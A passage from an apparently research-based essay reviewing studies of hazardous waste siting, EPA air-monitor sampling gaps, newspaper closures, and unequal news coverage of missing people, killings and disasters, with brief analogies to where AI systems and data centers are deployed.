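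The sample also leaves out facilities that closed before 1989, but one obvious bias from this would work against the finding. If protesters shut down old facilities in well-connected areas, the remaining ones would be in poorer and less white areas, and the early sitings would look more unequal than they were.

Evidence from other places is mixed. Saha and Mohai cite Hurley's (1997) study of 56 hazardous waste sites in St. Louis, which found that Black residents were not overrepresented near sites from before 1975 but were the majority near later ones. In Houston, Been (1994) found no disparity for two waste facilities from the 1950s but found one for five of the eight from the 1970s. However, Mitchell and colleagues (1999) studied 73 polluting facilities in South Carolina and found no overrepresentation of minorities in any decade, although rural facilities from the 1970s and 1980s were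 sited in lower-income areas.

In their national study, Mohai and Saha found racial disparities around facilities that opened as early as 1966–1970. Environmental concern was already growing by then, so this doesn't refute the Michigan result, but the national study has no period equivalent to the 1950s for comparison. The disparities were largest around 1980 and smaller around 1990, which they describe as close to the pattern in Michigan. They also write that Michigan's disparities persisted after 1990, but the Michigan study can't show this because no new commercial facility opened in the state during the 1990s.

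### Market, politics or discrimination

Researchers usually explain why hazardous waste facilities are disproportionately sited near poor and non-white people in one of three ways. The market explanation is that companies want cheap land, and poor and non-white people often live where land is cheap. The political explanation is that companies choose places where they expect the least opposition. The third explanation is discrimination, which could involve deliberate targeting by race or the lasting effects of zoning and housing rules that confined people of colour to areas near industry.

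*Testing for environmental racism* (Hamilton, 1995) tests the political explanation most directly, because it includes a measure of residents' ability to organise. Hamilton studied commercial hazardous waste facilities' plans to expand between 1987 and 1992. The postcodes where companies planned to add capacity were 25% non-white on average, compared with 18% for those with no net expansion. The best explanation for the choice of neighbourhood was how likely residents were to act together against an expansion, which Hamilton gauged by voter turnout. Mohai and Saha (2007) list Hamilton's study among those that found no independent effect of race.

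Turnout is useful because it measures general political participation rather than a reaction to a particular facility. But people with more money and education also vote more, so turnout may partly reflect those advantages. Expanding a facility is also a different decision from choosing a new site.

The market explanation fits some periods better than others. In the national study, property values had no clear effect on siting before 1981, but from 1981 on, facilities tended to go to tracts with lower values. Mohai and Saha take the earlier result as evidence against the market explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because house values are only a rough guide to the price of industrial land, and companies also need transport links and customers nearby. The occupation results are also hard to interpret. In four of the six periods, tracts with more professionals and managers were less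 likely to be near a new facility. These residents may be good at fighting permits, or they may live far from factories.

Race predicted siting in some periods even after Mohai and Saha controlled for property values and occupations. Deliberate discrimination would produce this pattern, but so would companies treating race as a sign that opposition would be weak. Saha and Mohai cite a 1984 consultants' report for the California Waste Management Board, which indicated that low-income and minority neighbourhoods might be less likely to oppose a waste plant. The political and racial explanations overlap, since a company that picks a Black neighbourhood because its residents have long had little power takes advantage of past discrimination, whatever its own motives.

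These explanations are hard to separate even in a well-documented case such as the Warren County landfill. According to GAO's 1983 report, the state screened more than 90 locations and narrowed them to two that it considered essentially equivalent. One was public land in Chatham County, which the county refused to sell. The state had no power to force a sale, so it took the site in Warren County. A federal court later rejected a request to halt the landfill on grounds of racial discrimination, stating that race had not been an issue and that the site was chosen mainly because it was available. Yet the Chatham site was unavailable because the county government could refuse to sell it. The Warren County site also met resistance, including two lawsuits that delayed construction for three years, but most of it came after the state had made its choice.

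Municipal landfills, which take ordinary rubbish, do not follow the same pattern. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) examined a national sample of them and found that the share of minority or low-income residents within a mile was higher than in the rest of the county at fewer than half. People may be less alarmed by ordinary rubbish, and so less likely to oppose a landfill and push it elsewhere. Or these landfills may need large plots of rural land.

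Of the three explanations, the political one has the best support, mainly from Hamilton's results and the timing in Michigan, although land prices probably also played a part from the 1980s on. But all of this evidence concerns resistance to facilities, and a company that avoids people who can block a project is not necessarily avoiding people who would notice and report an injury. The facilities were not secret, and by the 1980s companies had to apply openly for permits.

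Siting studies also do not establish how much injury occurred. They measure how many people live nearby, which is a form of exposure. GAO's 1983 report did not assess whether the four landfills put their neighbours at risk. Where air monitors are located is a separate matter, which affects whether anyone measures such a risk.

### What would count as siting for AI

Data centers are the closest AI parallel to hazardous waste sites, because each has an address, an opening date and neighbours. In 2024 the AI company xAI opened a large data center in southwest Memphis, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, and powered it partly with gas turbines. The building was a disused factory in an industrial area, so all three explanations could apply, as in Detroit. Permits and air measurements can show how much pollution the turbines may emit and what residents breathe, but not why the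 company chose the site. Finding out would require comparing many data centers with other places that had enough power and land, using distance from the site and the population before construction. The comparison would also have to separate centers with their own turbines from those that draw power from the grid, whose pollution may fall on people living near a distant power station.

Although software has no single location, deciding where and on whom to use it first is a reasonable equivalent of siting. A police force may test face recognition in one district, or a government may use an algorithm to look for fraud among welfare claimants before it uses one on company directors. To study these decisions, researchers would need a dated list of deployments that includes abandoned ones, a set of similar places or groups where the system could have been used, and a measure of their ability to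 object before the system was introduced. Voter turnout might serve for districts, as it did for Hamilton, but not for groups such as migrants who cannot vote.

Studies of AI harms could easily repeat the host-tract error. If a city that is 30% Black buys a system and uses it only in districts that are 80% Black, a study that compares cities will miss most of the disparity. The relevant population is the people the system makes decisions about, who may be a small part of the city's population.

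The analogy between waste and software is also weaker because hazardous waste has to go somewhere once a factory has produced it. A suburb that blocks a waste facility therefore increases the pressure on other places, but when a city rejects a piece of software, no other city has to take it. Opposition could still divert software if the developer needed somewhere to run a trial or had enough staff for only a few customers. Otherwise, the developer can sell to every willing buyer at once. Data centers are more like waste because a company that needs computing power has to build or rent it somewhere, although it may have a wider choice of locations.

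People also have to know about an automated system before they can resist it, and those it assesses often don't know about it. A company that expects no resistance anywhere has no reason to look for the place with the least. Some uses of AI may therefore resemble Michigan before 1970, when companies had little need to avoid well-connected neighbourhoods. If so, disparities caused by companies avoiding resistance would appear only after some groups, but not others, had learned to object.

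## Studies of gaps in monitoring and in local news

Siting studies compare places that differ in many ways besides their power to object. Researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of monitoring by studying the same places as monitoring changed, mostly in American air pollution control and in towns that lost a newspaper.

### Air monitors that run every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particle pollution in outdoor air and uses fixed monitors to check whether counties comply. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. Sampling particles takes a lot of manual work, so the EPA lets many sites run only one day in six, which roughly halves their cost. It publishes the calendar of sampling days before each year begins, so anyone can look up when the monitors will be on.

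Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether the air is cleaner on the one day in six when the monitors take samples. The monitors record nothing on the other five days, so Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates particle levels from how much sunlight the particles block. The readings run from 2001 to 2013 and cover 10 km by 10 km squares around 1,193 monitoring sites. A six-day cycle suits this test because weather and business don't follow one, and because the sampling days fall equally often on each day of the week.

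Pollution was 1.6% lower on sampling days than on the other five days, which all had about the same level. The gap is about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends.

Zou found no gap around sites that sample every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly follow the six-day calendar but measure hazardous pollutants that have no legal limit. At 490 sites that officials eventually shut down, the gap was about 2.1% while the sites operated, and it disappeared afterwards. These checks make it hard to attribute the gap to anything but the wish to look clean on sampling days.

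After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on what would have been sampling days and hardly changed on other days. So polluters had been cutting pollution on sampling days without moving it to the days in between. The deterrence model would predict this, and it means that even this predictable monitoring did some good. But the official record made the air look cleaner than it was, because it included only the days when polluters cut back.

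If a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, the gap was over 7%. If the level had been far below the limit, there was no gap. Zou doubts that factories produced this pattern by themselves, since they don't usually see last month's readings. Local governments do, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a sampling day, though the chance of a warning on any given day was only about 1%. Zou estimates that the sampling calendar influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. These are too few to explain much of the gap, but they suggest that some officials considered the calendar when deciding whether to issue a warning.

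A plant's ability to shift production between days also seems to matter. Counties with the largest gaps were more likely to have a concentration of wood-product factories, which run at about 60% of capacity and can make such shifts. Shifting production would be expensive for coal power plants, which often run around the clock.

More frequent sampling may reduce the problem. At sites that sample every third day, Zou estimated the gap at under 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) describes a September 2025 report in which the EPA's inspector general found that fine-particle pollution was 9% higher at every-third-day sites when they were not collecting data, and about 4% higher when some daily monitors were down. Higher pollution during breakdowns is weaker evidence than higher pollution on scheduled off-days, because a wildfire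 can both pollute the air and cut the power. The inspector general also found worse air during offline periods at nearly 36% of the sites that sample less than daily. If any difference counted as "worse", that would not be suspicious, since about half of the sites would have worse air during those periods by chance alone.

### Monitors that go silent

State and local governments run most of the monitors that determine whether they have met air pollution limits, so they may be able to choose when a monitor is off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for evidence of such choices by comparing monitor shutdowns with air quality alerts. Governments base the alerts on their own forecasts, so an alert shows that officials expected bad air. If shutdowns were unrelated to pollution, they would be no more common on alert days than on others.

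Mu and colleagues started with a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that officials were suspected of switching off during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on days with air-quality alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed a similar pattern. At the usual 5% threshold, about 65 of those monitors would look suspicious by chance alone. The researchers used statistical methods designed for this problem, and a cluster is also less likely to arise by chance than a single suspicious monitor. The pattern doesn't prove that officials switched monitors off deliberately, because hot or dirty air might also make equipment fail.

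A monitor that misses the most polluted days records an average that is too low. In an invented example, pollution is 30 units on 10 alert days and 10 units on 90 other days, so the true average is 12. If the monitor misses a third of the alert days, the recorded average is about 11.4, which could bring a county under its limit.

The Jersey City case differs from *Unwatched Pollution*, where pollution changed in response to monitoring. In Jersey City, the monitoring changed in response to expected pollution, so the monitor was less likely to be recording when pollution was highest. Nothing suggests that the air got worse because the monitor was off.

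### Who lives near a monitor

Neither study shows who breathed the extra pollution. Zou described the industries and history of violations in the counties with large gaps, but not their residents' race or income. Other researchers disagree about whether the monitoring network covers different groups equally.

Kelly, Cova and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Regulatory Air Quality Monitor Locations*, mapped 7,771 monitors for six pollutants against 237,631 census block groups, small areas with a median of about 1,250 residents. They counted a block group as monitored if the centre of its population fell within the area a monitor represents. After adjusting for population, they found that block groups with more non-white residents had slightly fewer monitors for most pollutants. The gaps were generally largest for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and for American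 Indians and Alaska Natives. Where either group made up 2.7% of residents rather than 1%, there were about 4% fewer particle monitors and 9% fewer sulphur dioxide monitors.

The University of Utah's press release *Whose air quality are we monitoring?* described the monitors as disproportionately located in predominantly white neighbourhoods, which is misleading without the adjustment. In the raw figures, the median block group with particle monitoring is 69% white and the median one without it is 74% white, because monitors are mostly in and around cities. Miranda, Edwards and colleagues had compared whole counties in *Making the Environmental Justice Grade* (2011) and concluded that Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely to have monitoring data for the same reason.

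Haskell-Craig, Josey and colleagues (2025), in *Equity in the Distribution of Regulatory PM2.5 Monitors*, studied only fine particles (PM2.5, those up to 2.5 micrometres across) and measured the distance from each census tract to the nearest monitor. Measuring distance avoids the boundary problem that affected the waste studies. They also compared tracts with similar pollution, which Kelly and colleagues did not. They found no systematic racial disparity, but poorer tracts were closer to a monitor than richer ones in cities and farther away in rural areas. The rural difference is small for a typical tract, which is about 42 km from the nearest monitor if 14% of its residents are poor and 44 km if 24% are. But some tracts are very remote, such as those in Hidalgo County, Texas, which are 72 km from a monitor and have poverty rates above 30% and particle levels well above the rural average.

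Many counties have only one monitor, so any location will cover some residents better than others. Lexington, Kentucky, and Greensboro, North Carolina, are similar in size and have one monitor each, but only Lexington's is in and near tracts with many Black residents. Haskell-Craig and colleagues point out that a map of monitors can't show whether officials considered race.

Counties that had to decide where to put a new monitor provide better evidence on motive. Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022) reports that two economists, Alan Krupnick and Corbett Grainger, had found monitors just outside pollution hotspots in some counties, perhaps because regulators wanted to avoid the cost of a violation. Grainger and Schreiber's *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?* (2019) used satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide to locate hotspots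 and test whether income and race affected these decisions. In counties that already violated the limits, state and local agencies were more likely to put a new monitor at a hotspot if its residents were poorer or less white. Grainger and Schreiber found no such preference in counties that still met the limits, which could lose that status if a monitor found a hotspot. This is consistent with officials avoiding bad news in poor neighbourhoods, but the two types of county may differ in other ways.

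### The hotspots that the network misses

Distance to a monitor is only a rough guide to whether the network detects a problem. Wang, Marshall and Apte (2024), in *U.S. Ambient Air Monitoring Network Has Inadequate Coverage under New PM2.5 Standard*, estimated detection more directly. They used a statistical model of fine-particle levels in every census tract to find those above the annual limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, which the EPA had just lowered from 12. They then checked whether any monitor in the same urban area was also in a place above the limit. About 44 million people lived in tracts above the limit, and the network missed 2.8 million of them.

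Wang and colleagues emphasise that people of colour make up 50% of residents in the missed hotspots, compared with 42% of the population. But people of colour make up 68% of residents in the hotspots that the network detects. The paper's percentages can be used to estimate roughly how likely each group is to live in a hotspot, and how likely the network is to miss that hotspot. Low-income areas here are tracts with a median household income below $51,168.

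| Group | Share living in a hotspot | Share of those hotspot residents whom the network misses |
|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 22% | 5% |
| White people | 8% | 10% |
| Residents of low-income areas | 14% | 9% |
| Residents of other areas | 14% | 5% |

People of colour are nearly three times as likely as white people to live in a pollution hotspot, but the monitoring network detects a larger share of their hotspots, perhaps because many people of colour live in large cities with several monitors. Residents of low-income areas have an average chance of living in a hotspot but a higher chance that it goes undetected. The idea that detection is weakest for marginalized people therefore holds here for income but not for race, and weak detection can't explain the racial gap in pollution.

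The missed hotspots average 9.2 micrograms, barely above the limit, so a small error in the model could put many of them below it. Wang and colleagues got similar results with other data and definitions. They estimate that ten well-placed monitors would cut the number of people in missed hotspots by two thirds, to about 0.9 million, but that low-income areas would benefit less than others. A planner who tries to cover as many people as possible will tend to choose populous places, so poor rural areas may stay unmonitored.

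### Changes to the network since 2024

The network has been changing since these studies collected their data. According to Eos, the EPA revised its monitoring requirements when it lowered the limit, and new or relocated sites must be running by 2027. But the Trump administration has asked a federal court to strike down the lower limit, according to *Breathing the Consequences* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supports the limit. If the old limit returned, nearly all of the missed hotspots would no longer count as violations.

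Michigan Public (2025) reported in April that monitoring programmes across the country were losing funds. This continues a longer decline in monitoring. According to the news organisation Floodlight's analysis of EPA data, the number of government air monitors fell by nearly half between 2004 and 2025, and the networks for benzene and vinyl chloride, which both cause cancer, shrank by more than half. The U.S. Senate's *Public Health Air Quality Act* (2025), a bill introduced in December, would require more monitoring at the boundaries of polluting facilities and in affected communities.

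In March 2025 the US State Department stopped publishing air quality readings from its embassies and consulates but told them to keep their monitors running, the Associated Press reported. The programme covered more than 80 countries, according to Environmental Health News' *U.S. stops global air quality monitoring at embassies*. The change could make a useful natural experiment. Most research cannot separate the effect of measuring pollution from the effect of telling people about it, but here the measuring was supposed to continue after the publishing stopped, so researchers could use satellite data to check whether the air got worse.

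### When a local newspaper closes

Newspapers monitor less systematically, but they can draw attention to almost any kind of misconduct. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter) studied 33 closures of US daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, using a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies for offences such as unsafe workplaces, pollution and fraud. It compared company facilities in the affected counties with other facilities in the same state that had not lost a newspaper, for three years before and after each closure.

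After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Heese and colleagues infer that the additional violations were more serious than usual, but the way they measured the changes could produce this gap even if they weren't. Most facilities have no violations in most years, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers took the logarithm of one plus the number of violations and of one plus the penalty in dollars. If an extra 1.5 in every 100 facilities went from no violations to one each year, with the typical penalty of $15,000, the measure of violations would rise by about 1% and the measure of penalties by about 15%, close to the published figures. Those extra 0.015 violations per facility would be about 9% of the yearly average of 0.16, so the 1.1% probably understates the rise in violations.

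Three results are evidence against the possibility that a struggling local economy explains the pattern, since it could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to break rules. Violations were not rising faster in the affected counties before the closures. The effect was concentrated in counties with few newspapers, where a closure removes more of the scrutiny. Heese and colleagues also found that violations rose after closures connected with the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety.

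### Why recorded violations can understate the effect

Heese and colleagues could count only the violations that regulators detected, and closing a newspaper may make detection harder. Suppose companies in a county commit 100 violations a year and regulators detect half of them, so 50 are recorded. After the newspaper closes, violations rise to 120, but regulators get fewer leads and detect only 45%, so 54 are recorded. Recorded violations have risen by only 8%, although actual violations have risen by 20%. If regulators detected 40%, only 48 would be recorded, and the closure would seem to have improved companies' behaviour.

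The estimates could instead be too high if regulators inspected more often to make up for the lost newspaper. Heese and colleagues found no significant change in workplace safety inspections, so they are probably right that their estimates are a lower bound.

They also examined toxic emissions, which large plants must report to the EPA every year whether or not they break any law. At 862 facilities, emissions rose by about 18.3% after a closure. This measure is a useful check because it doesn't depend on regulators catching violations. But the companies produce the figures themselves and might be less careful or less honest when they expect nobody to read them, in which case the 18.3% is also too low.

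### Newspapers and toxic emissions

In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) used the same emissions reports to study newspapers that were still open. The paper begins with two Chevron oil refineries that had similar emissions in 2003. Local newspapers named the one in Contra Costa County, California, as a top polluter in five articles within two days of the data's release, and in ten more over the next few years. By 2009, that refinery's emissions had fallen by 50%. The other refinery, in Jackson County, Mississippi, had only one newspaper within 20 miles and got no coverage. Its emissions fell by 7%.

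Two refineries are weak evidence, so Campa compared each of thousands of plants with others in the same industry group, county and year. Plants with more newspapers nearby emitted less. Estimated emissions were 15% lower for a plant in an area with very many newspapers (the 95th percentile) than for one in an area with very few (the 5th). A later version of the study followed plants over time. After newspapers covered the emissions of plants that made consumer goods, those plants cut their emissions by 29% relative to plants without coverage. Emissions in the two groups had followed similar trends before the coverage.

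The second result is better evidence of cause, since newspapers are not located at random. But only 4% of the 20 largest polluters in each state received any coverage, according to Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*. Campa estimated in 2012 that removing every newspaper near a plant would raise total emissions by only 3%, and emissions from plants that make consumer goods by 11%. Publicity can therefore have a large effect on the companies that get it but a small effect on overall pollution.

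### Whether marginalized groups bear the increase

Companies and officials responded to monitoring in these studies, but the average response was often modest. It was larger when a penalty was close or a newspaper had named the polluter. The studies provide much less evidence about who suffers when monitoring is weak. Zou, Heese and colleagues, and Campa did not set out to measure whether the additional harm fell on poor or non-white people.

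Findings about unmonitored days do not necessarily apply to every neglected place. Zou estimated that average pollution rose by about 0.9% when a monitoring site that sampled every sixth day closed, an increase too small to distinguish from no change. If the absence of a monitor has a similar effect elsewhere, it will not explain large differences in pollution between groups.

Missing a violation may do more damage, because no one is then required to reduce the pollution. Haskell-Craig and colleagues cite earlier research in which counties that faced restrictions because their monitors recorded high pollution cut fine particles by an average of 0.47 to 2.77 micrograms per cubic metre over three years. People in a missed hotspot may not get that improvement. Since the network misses a larger share of hotspot residents in low-income areas, the loss of this improvement is the most plausible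 way for weak monitoring to cause extra harm to a marginalized group. However, the evidence comes from separate studies, and no one has shown the whole sequence in one place.

The newspaper studies give some reason to expect the opposite pattern. Heese and colleagues found that the effect of closures was concentrated among facilities owned by large companies and by companies that local newspapers had often covered. Where newspapers had given companies little coverage, closures removed less deterrence. Campa's theory also assumes that residents are well off enough to care more about the harm a polluting plant does to their health than about the jobs it provides. Poor communities may therefore get less protection from a newspaper while it is open and lose less when it closes, though they could still be worse off both before and after the closure.

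The six-day calendar is probably the most useful comparison for AI. Polluters did most to look clean when they knew the schedule, were close to a penalty and could adjust cheaply. A company that knows which languages or months an auditor will sample could assign its human reviewers only to those, more easily than a power plant could adjust its emissions. Whether companies do this is an open question. Answering it would require checking the unsampled cases, as the satellite did for the other five days.

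## Unequal attention to victims

Newspaper closures show how companies behave when fewer reporters are watching, but not whose injuries those reporters had covered. To measure that, researchers need a list of victims that doesn't depend on news coverage, such as police records of missing people and killings.

### Missing people in the news

In 2013, kidnappers took two American teenagers within a few months of each other. CNN's website alone ran more than 20 articles and 30 video segments about Hannah Anderson, a white 16-year-old from California, and the FBI found her alive after a week. Aaron Hubbard, a Black 17-year-old from Chicago, got a handful of local stories, and police found his body after eight days. Sommers (2016) opens *Missing White Woman Syndrome* with these cases but doesn't rely on them, because they also differed in other ways, such as police having a suspect early in Anderson's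 case.

Sommers collected every article about a missing person that four news websites published in 2013, and compared the people in them with the FBI's file of missing persons. Sommers found that Black people and men were less likely than others to appear in the news at all, and that those who did appear got fewer articles.

Hill (2021), who interviewed Sommers for *Missing in the media*, reports that the four sites were those of CNN, the Chicago Tribune, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution and the Minneapolis Star Tribune. White women and girls made up about a third of missing people but were the subject of about half of the articles. On these figures, they got about twice as many articles per missing person as everyone else. That ratio combines the two stages, because it counts people who got no coverage as well as people who got a lot.

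The one-third figure is an estimate because the FBI published the number of missing people by race and by sex but not by the two together, which Sommers names as a main limitation. The FBI also doesn't separate Hispanic people from other white people, so the true share of non-Hispanic white women among the missing is probably lower. The gap could also have other explanations, because the analysis of how much coverage people got accounted for wealth only through the typical income of the area and didn't consider the missing people's attractiveness or unusual features of their cases.

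The result for men shows that a group can get less attention without being marginalized. Men as a group do not lack money or access to courts, yet missing men get less news coverage than missing women.

### Whether the advantage belongs only to white women

In *Media Messages Surrounding Missing Women and Girls*, Slakoff and Fradella (2019) searched 11 US newspapers from 2010, 2011, 2017 and 2018 for articles about missing women and girls. They read every sixth result and could establish the missing person's race in 194 relevant articles. Their study is the source of a common claim that newspapers neglect Black women in particular, while other women of colour get about as much coverage as white women.

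The table shows their figures. The last column is a recalculation that counts each woman once, using their list of women who appeared in more than one article.

| Group | Estimated share of missing women and girls | Share of articles | Share of women and girls in the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, including Hispanic | 59% | 68% | 64% |
| Black | 34% | 20% | 22% |
| Other | 4% | 12% | 14% |

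Women in the "other" category got 3.3 times their expected share of articles, compared with 1.15 times for white women and 0.58 times for Black women. The claim that white women and "other" women fare equally well comes from subtracting each group's share of the missing from its share of the articles. The differences are similar, at 8.8 points for white women and 8.6 for "other" women, but 8.6 points is a much bigger advantage for a small group.

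The results for the "other" category are weak evidence that newspapers favour Asian or Native American women. The category contains only 23 women and girls, and Slakoff and Fradella included Middle Eastern women in it, while the FBI figures they compared it with cover Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander people. The study also can't be used to assess coverage of Latinas, because it counts them as white.

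The evidence that white women are overrepresented is weak. When each woman is counted only once, their share is 64% against an expected 59%, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample of 162 women. The person with the most articles was Milly Dowler, a murdered English schoolgirl who would not be in the FBI's figures. Black women's share is 22% against an expected 34%, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance. Of the 19 women and girls with more than one article, 16 were white, but the sample is less informative about repeat coverage because reading only every sixth article misses most repeats.

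A third analysis suggests much larger differences. Columbia Journalism Review's *How much coverage are you worth?* (2022) sampled 3,600 articles that US news organizations published between January and November 2021. Working with an advertising agency, the magazine matched the people in them to NamUs, a US Department of Justice database of missing and unidentified people, and used the results to build an online tool that predicts how many stories a missing person would get. The tool predicted 67 stories for a young white woman missing in New York, 17 for a Latino man of the same age, and four or fewer for a middle-aged Black man.

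These predictions are harder to assess than the other results. The article does not explain the calculation, and its examples change sex, race, age and city together, so they don't isolate the effect of race. The sample also covers the months when Gabby Petito, a young white woman, disappeared on a road trip and became national news. A few cases like hers could raise the average for young white women even if most of them got no more attention than anyone else.

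The three analyses also used different comparison populations.

| Analysis | News | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| Sommers | Four websites, 2013 | Open cases in the FBI's file |
| Slakoff and Fradella | 11 newspapers, four years | People reported missing to police in 2018, about 613,000 |
| Columbia Journalism Review | 3,600 articles, 2021 | Cases in NamUs |

Police close most missing-person cases quickly, and a teenager who comes home the same evening is rarely news. Open cases are therefore a better comparison than all reports, although they leave out people whom police found soon after their cases were publicized. The choice makes little difference for Black people, who were 34% of people reported missing in 2018 and, according to PBS's *When a Black person goes missing*, 31% of cases still open at the end of 2022. Slakoff and Fradella's 22% is well below both.

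The analyses agree that missing Black people get too little coverage relative to their numbers. They disagree about whether white women have an advantage over other non-Black women. Settling that would take a list of individual cases with race, Hispanic origin, sex, age and length of disappearance, which none of the analyses has. Sommers asked the FBI to release an anonymized version of its file for this purpose.

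The police lists are also biased. Natalie Wilson, who co-founded the Black and Missing Foundation, told Hill that police tend to classify missing children of colour as runaways. If so, police may be slower to search for them or to alert reporters, and part of what looks like editors' prejudice could result from police decisions. PBS adds that the national data are a patchwork and probably an undercount. If a missing person's family never contacts the police, the case is absent from both the news and the figures researchers use to check news coverage.

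### Killings in Chicago

Killings are easier to study because police record nearly all of them. *Whose Lives Matter?* (White, Stuart and Morrissey, 2021) covers the 762 killings in Chicago in 2016, one of the city's deadliest years. The researchers matched 2,245 news articles to police records and measured how much coverage each victim received and whether an article treated the victim as a whole person, for example by mentioning that they were a parent or a member of a community.

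Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find news coverage in Chicago disproportionately devalues Black and Hispanic lives* (2020) reports that white victims were the subject of 3.8 articles on average, Black victims 2.8 and Hispanic victims 2.6. Some differences between neighbourhoods were larger. Victims killed in mostly white neighbourhoods got about 450 more words than those killed in mostly Black ones. Articles treated 35% of victims in white neighbourhoods as whole people, compared with 17% in Black neighbourhoods and 18% in Hispanic ones.

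The Marshall Project's *When Does Murder Make The News?* (2020) reports that killings in white neighbourhoods got the most coverage, whatever the victim's race. But only 4% of the victims, about 30 people, were white, and few Black victims died in white neighbourhoods. A handful of prominent cases could therefore account for much of the difference in coverage between, for example, Black victims killed in white neighbourhoods and those killed elsewhere.

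Rarity probably explains some of the gap between neighbourhoods, since a killing is more surprising on a quiet street. Peter Nickeas, who covered violence for the Chicago Tribune, told The Marshall Project that a shrinking newsroom could not keep up with 800 murders, let alone the 3,200 people who survived being shot. But rarity does not explain the whole gap, because the researchers found that racial disparities persisted after they controlled for each neighbourhood's homicide rate.

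Nickeas's point reverses the usual argument that weak attention leads to harm. If reporters can write only so many detailed stories, attention per victim falls as the number of victims rises. A newsroom that can write 100 profiles a year could cover a quarter of victims if there were 400 killings, but only an eighth if there were 800. A researcher comparing the two years would find more harm when attention was weaker, even though the weaker attention had caused none of it.

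### Competing news and disaster relief

Unequal coverage matters more if officials respond to it, and there is some sign that they do. Slakoff and Fradella cite Kulig and Cullen (2017), who found that more than 86% of the US laws named after victims and passed between 1990 and 2016 honoured white victims. They also cite a study of homicides in Los Angeles County as evidence that police work harder on a case after it gets coverage. Sommers thought in 2016 that this question needed more research, and a list of work by Sommers (2025) still described a study of coverage and police investigations as in progress.

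A shocking crime attracts both reporters and detectives, so the cases with the most coverage would get the most police work even if newspapers had no influence. Measuring the effect of coverage requires something that changes coverage without changing the case.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) found that US relief for disaster victims depended partly on what else was in the news. It covered 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them. US television networks had fixed-length evening news programmes, so a big story left less time for a flood or a storm. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks didn't cover the storm, and its victims got no US relief. About a year earlier, when there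 was less other news, television had covered a storm of similar size in India, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

To test this across all the disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg used two measures of competing news. One was whether the Olympic Games took place soon after the disaster. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes the evening news gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. They controlled for each disaster's country, year, month and type.

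When the top three items took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. If the competing news affected relief only by displacing coverage, then about three in four disasters that lost coverage also lost relief as a result. The full calculation, which combines both measures and allows for the numbers killed and affected, gives an imprecise estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The true effect could be as low as about 20 points.

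This supports a causal claim because the amount of competing news is unrelated to how badly the victims needed help. Olympic dates don't depend on when disasters happen or how severe they are, and Eisensee and Strömberg confirmed that neither measure of competing news was related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected. A simple comparison of disasters with and without coverage doesn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of severity. It shows a 29-point difference, which roughly halves after adjusting for deaths and the number of people affected.

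The weakest step is the assumption that competing news affects relief only through coverage of disasters. A crisis or scandal might also distract officials themselves from a distant flood. To address this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the most political Olympics and, separately, looked only at periods when the news was quiet or ordinary. The estimates were similar in both checks, though less precise in the second. Some doubt remains because, with the Olympics alone as the measure, coverage appears to raise the chance of relief by an impossible 110 percentage points. Sampling error could explain that figure, but so could officials paying less attention to disasters during the Games.

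The 68-point effect also applies only to disasters that get on television only when little else is happening. A catastrophe such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake will get relief with or without coverage, and many small disasters will get none either way. Averaged over all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage is unlikely to raise the chance of relief by more than about 16 points.

The networks reported about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. They covered under 5% of disasters in Africa and over 15% in Europe. After allowing for the type and size of disaster, an African disaster had to kill about 45 times as many people as a European one to have the same chance of coverage. That multiple depends heavily on the assumption that each tenfold rise in deaths adds the same amount to the chance of coverage, but the gap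 is clearly large. More recent coverage is also skewed towards sudden events. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 123 countries since 2016 and found that foreign media gave more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

However, low coverage did not always mean little help. The US sent relief to 30% of droughts and 68% of insect infestations, compared with 21% of earthquakes. Officials evidently had ways to learn about slow disasters besides the press, and other reasons to act, though drought victims might have received still more help if television had shown them.

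The study measures whether relief was sent, not whether it saved lives. In most of these years, a declaration let the ambassador spend up to $25,000 at first, though larger sums could follow. If the relief budget is limited, coverage may move aid from one group of victims to another without increasing the total.

### Whether offenders choose people nobody will miss

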